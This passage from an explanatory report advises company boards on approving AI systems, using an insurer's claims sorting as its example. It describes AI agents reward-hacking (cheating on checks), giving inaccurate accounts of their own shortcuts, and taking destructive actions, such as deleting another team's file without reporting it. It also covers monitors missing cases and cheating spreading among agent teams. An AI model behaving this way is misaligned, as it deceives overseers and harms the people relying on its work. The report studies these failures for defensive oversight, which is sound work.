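A board with a small research budget should therefore spend it on things it can reuse. For example, a set of 800 urgent claims with the correct answers can test next year's version and a rival supplier's product. The insurer should keep the claims private, since a supplier that has seen them could train its system to pass the test.

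### Missing regulators

Many AI uses, including most in insurance, recruitment and office work, reach a board without a regulator's review or any trial data. The board therefore can't rely on health care's division of labour between regulator and assessor, and has to ask the basic safety questions itself or pay someone else to.

Developers' own safety policies fill little of the gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published policies of 12 AI developers against 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors.

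Low scores do not prove that the developers behave carelessly, because Stelling and colleagues assessed written commitments rather than practice. Their organisation, SaferAI, also helped to develop the framework behind the criteria. California now requires large developers to publish such policies and can fine them up to $1 million per violation, which may make the commitments firmer.

Even a perfect score would be of little use to the insurer, because these policies concern catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. A developer could keep every promise in its policy and still sell a model that often misreads claim forms. The board needs contract terms for matters a regulator would otherwise cover, such as notice of serious faults, access to test results and the right to test the product independently.

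### Missing measures and outside losses

A company has no equivalent of the QALY. NICE can compare a cancer drug with a hip implant because both improve health, but a company has to compare benefits such as faster claims processing, fewer complaints and better job adverts, and no single threshold would be fair to all of them.

The QALY is incomplete too. In a consultation on assessing devices and software, respondents told NICE that its methods should do more to count wider effects, such as time off work and the cost of travelling to appointments. But unlike a company's accounts, which mainly measure effects on the company itself, the QALY does at least measure what happens to patients.

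Spending can be a misleading measure of need. Hussein and colleagues describe an algorithm that used patients' health care costs to measure how ill they were, and wrongly rated Black patients as healthier than white patients. Cost was easy to measure, and the developers could have reported excellent accuracy at predicting it.

Counting losses to people outside the company can also reverse the result of a calculation. A company's telephone assistant might save £300,000 a year in staff time but add ten minutes to each of 400,000 calls. Customers would lose almost 67,000 hours, worth about £667,000 at £10 an hour. That is more than twice the saving, and none of it would appear in the company's accounts. The £10 figure is debatable, but the loss would exceed the saving at any value above £4.50 an hour.

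A board therefore needs to change NICE's method. It can keep the comparator and the opportunity cost, but it should list effects on the company and on outsiders in separate columns, in natural units if nobody can agree on a price. Cuneo and colleagues cite an international standard, ISO/IEC 42005, that asks organisations to consider effects on clients, employees and society.

A company isn't a health service and needn't maximise everyone's welfare, as some executives will object, but the board still has to know about the 67,000 hours. The directors can then decide openly whether to accept the customers' loss, pay for more staff or improve the assistant.

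### Agents that cheat on tasks

An AI agent is a system that takes actions on its own, such as editing files or sending messages. Agents sometimes pass a task's checks without achieving its purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, an agent that processes claims might clear its backlog by marking difficult ones as duplicates.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of test runs in which agents cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. The rates for five of the 20 models differ enormously:

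| Developer | Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

If a board approved "a Gemini model" after seeing good results from Neon, the department could later switch to 3.8 Flash, perhaps to save money, without asking the board again. The rate of cheating in these tests would rise almost eightfold. Even Neon and Hydrogen, which are from the same generation, have cheating rates that differ by a factor of more than two. An approval should therefore name the model and the version.

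The tracker can help a board choose which models to test, but it can't replace the tests. A company's own tasks may offer more or fewer chances to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios, and the difference between 0.8% and 1.1% is too small to justify choosing one model over another. The kind of cheating matters as well as the rate. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

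High scores on other tests may come from cheating. The US standards agency NIST describes agents that solved test problems using information they wouldn't have in the real setting. A board that saw only the score would overestimate how well such an agent would perform in real use.

Reviewers can't rely on an AI agent to tell them whether it behaved properly. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models in a set of British government cybersecurity tests took banned shortcuts. When testers later asked the models about this behaviour, they called it wrong less than half the time. The government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used another AI model to look for cheating, and treats its counts as minimum estimates because that monitor may miss cases.

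Cuneo and colleagues recommend keeping an agent's account of its work separate from the system's record of what it did. They also suggest enforcing important limits outside the agent where possible. For example, if the claims agent must never make a payment, the insurer should give it no access to the payment system instead of relying on an instruction not to pay.

Boards can also test agents on tasks that contain deliberate shortcuts. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds these into its tasks so that software can detect when an agent takes one, since human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable. The insurer could create 200 test claims that an agent can close without opening, then count how many it closes that way.

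Testing one agent alone may still miss what happens in a group. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat:

| What the agents had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| A teammate's cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
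| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat on an earlier problem, before starting a new one | 70% |
| An empty record on an earlier problem, before starting a new one | 32% |

Rejecting a cheat was therefore not enough once other agents could see it. A company that plans to use a team of agents with a shared record should test the whole team with that record, and should both reject any cheats and remove them from the record.

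Testing before approval can overstate how well both drugs and AI agents will perform in use, but the problem is milder for drugs. Patients in a trial often get closer attention than they would in ordinary care, so a treatment may do worse once the trial is over. Agents, unlike drugs, can also copy shortcuts from one another. Testing agents before approval is still necessary, but the board should trust it less than a good drug trial and rely more on limited access and on checks during use.

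### Advantages of software over medicines

The comparison so far leaves out several advantages that software has over drugs. A company can log every input and output, run a new version beside the old one, release it to a few users at first, and switch it off in a minute.

The biggest advantage of AI systems over drugs and devices is parallel testing. Two versions of a program can sort the same claim, whereas a patient can't take two drugs for the same heart attack to see which works better. Hussein and colleagues found that published frameworks commonly recommend running a system silently, or in "shadow" form, before anyone relies on it.

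The insurer can compare two versions using far fewer claims if both sort the same ones. Suppose the current version puts 6% of urgent claims in the wrong queue and a new one puts 4% there. If the insurer gave each version different claims, it would need about 1,860 per version, or 3,720 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If both versions sort the same claims, and the new one corrects errors on 3% of them but makes new errors on 1%, the insurer needs about 780 claims, and it already has 800.

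Staged release also limits the damage from a bad version, and developers can quickly restore the previous one. OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in about a day, whereas a hospital that has implanted a faulty device in 500 patients can't quickly reverse the implants. Where a board can use these methods, it can reasonably approve a small trial on less evidence than NICE would want for a drug.

Silent tests and logs work best for checking the system's own output. Reviewers can't learn from a silent test whether staff will trust a wrong answer, or from a log of sorted claims that a customer gave up and paid for the repair.

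Switching off an agent also doesn't undo what it has done. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of AI agents misbehaving. An AI classifier rated 121 of them (3.4%) as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm, and marked 622 as involving destructive actions. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about a disaster than about a routine task, so these counts don't measure how often agents cause harm. The reports are still a good reason to keep backups and require a person's approval before an agent deletes anything.

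### When the old way of working is gone

The off switch is least useful once an organisation can no longer work without the system. If the insurer skipped the team leaders' monthly practice and moved several of them to other jobs, those who remained might be able to sort only 100 of the roughly 160 online claims it receives each working day.

If the insurer then has to stop the system, 60 claims a day go unsorted. Retraining and hiring take 20 working days, by which time 1,200 claims are waiting, about 24 of them urgent. Even if the enlarged team can sort 200 a day, it needs another 30 working days to clear the backlog. Normal service therefore takes ten weeks to return, although switching the system off takes only a minute. At the worst point, a customer with a burst pipe would wait more than seven working days for someone to read the claim.

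Going back to an earlier version avoids this only if that version doesn't have the same fault and the supplier still runs it.

Other systems may also depend on the output. If the insurer automatically books a plumber for every claim in the fast queue, stopping the sorting also stops the bookings. Before approving such a connection, the board should ask the department to switch the system off for a day and see what else stops working.

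Lost skills also weaken the testing advantage. The insurer can always compare two versions of the software, but once nobody sorts claims by hand, it can't tell whether either is better than people. A small pilot won't reveal this problem, because staff still do most of the work the old way and stay in practice. NICE's fracture committee had a similar worry when it suggested that staff read each X-ray before looking at the software's answer.

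The easily gathered evidence that software offers therefore depends partly on paying to keep the alternative available. For the insurer, that means one day of manual sorting a month and enough trained people to handle 160 claims a day. If the claims department wants to count those people's salaries as savings, the board should treat the deployment as hard to reverse and require the stronger evidence that such a decision needs.
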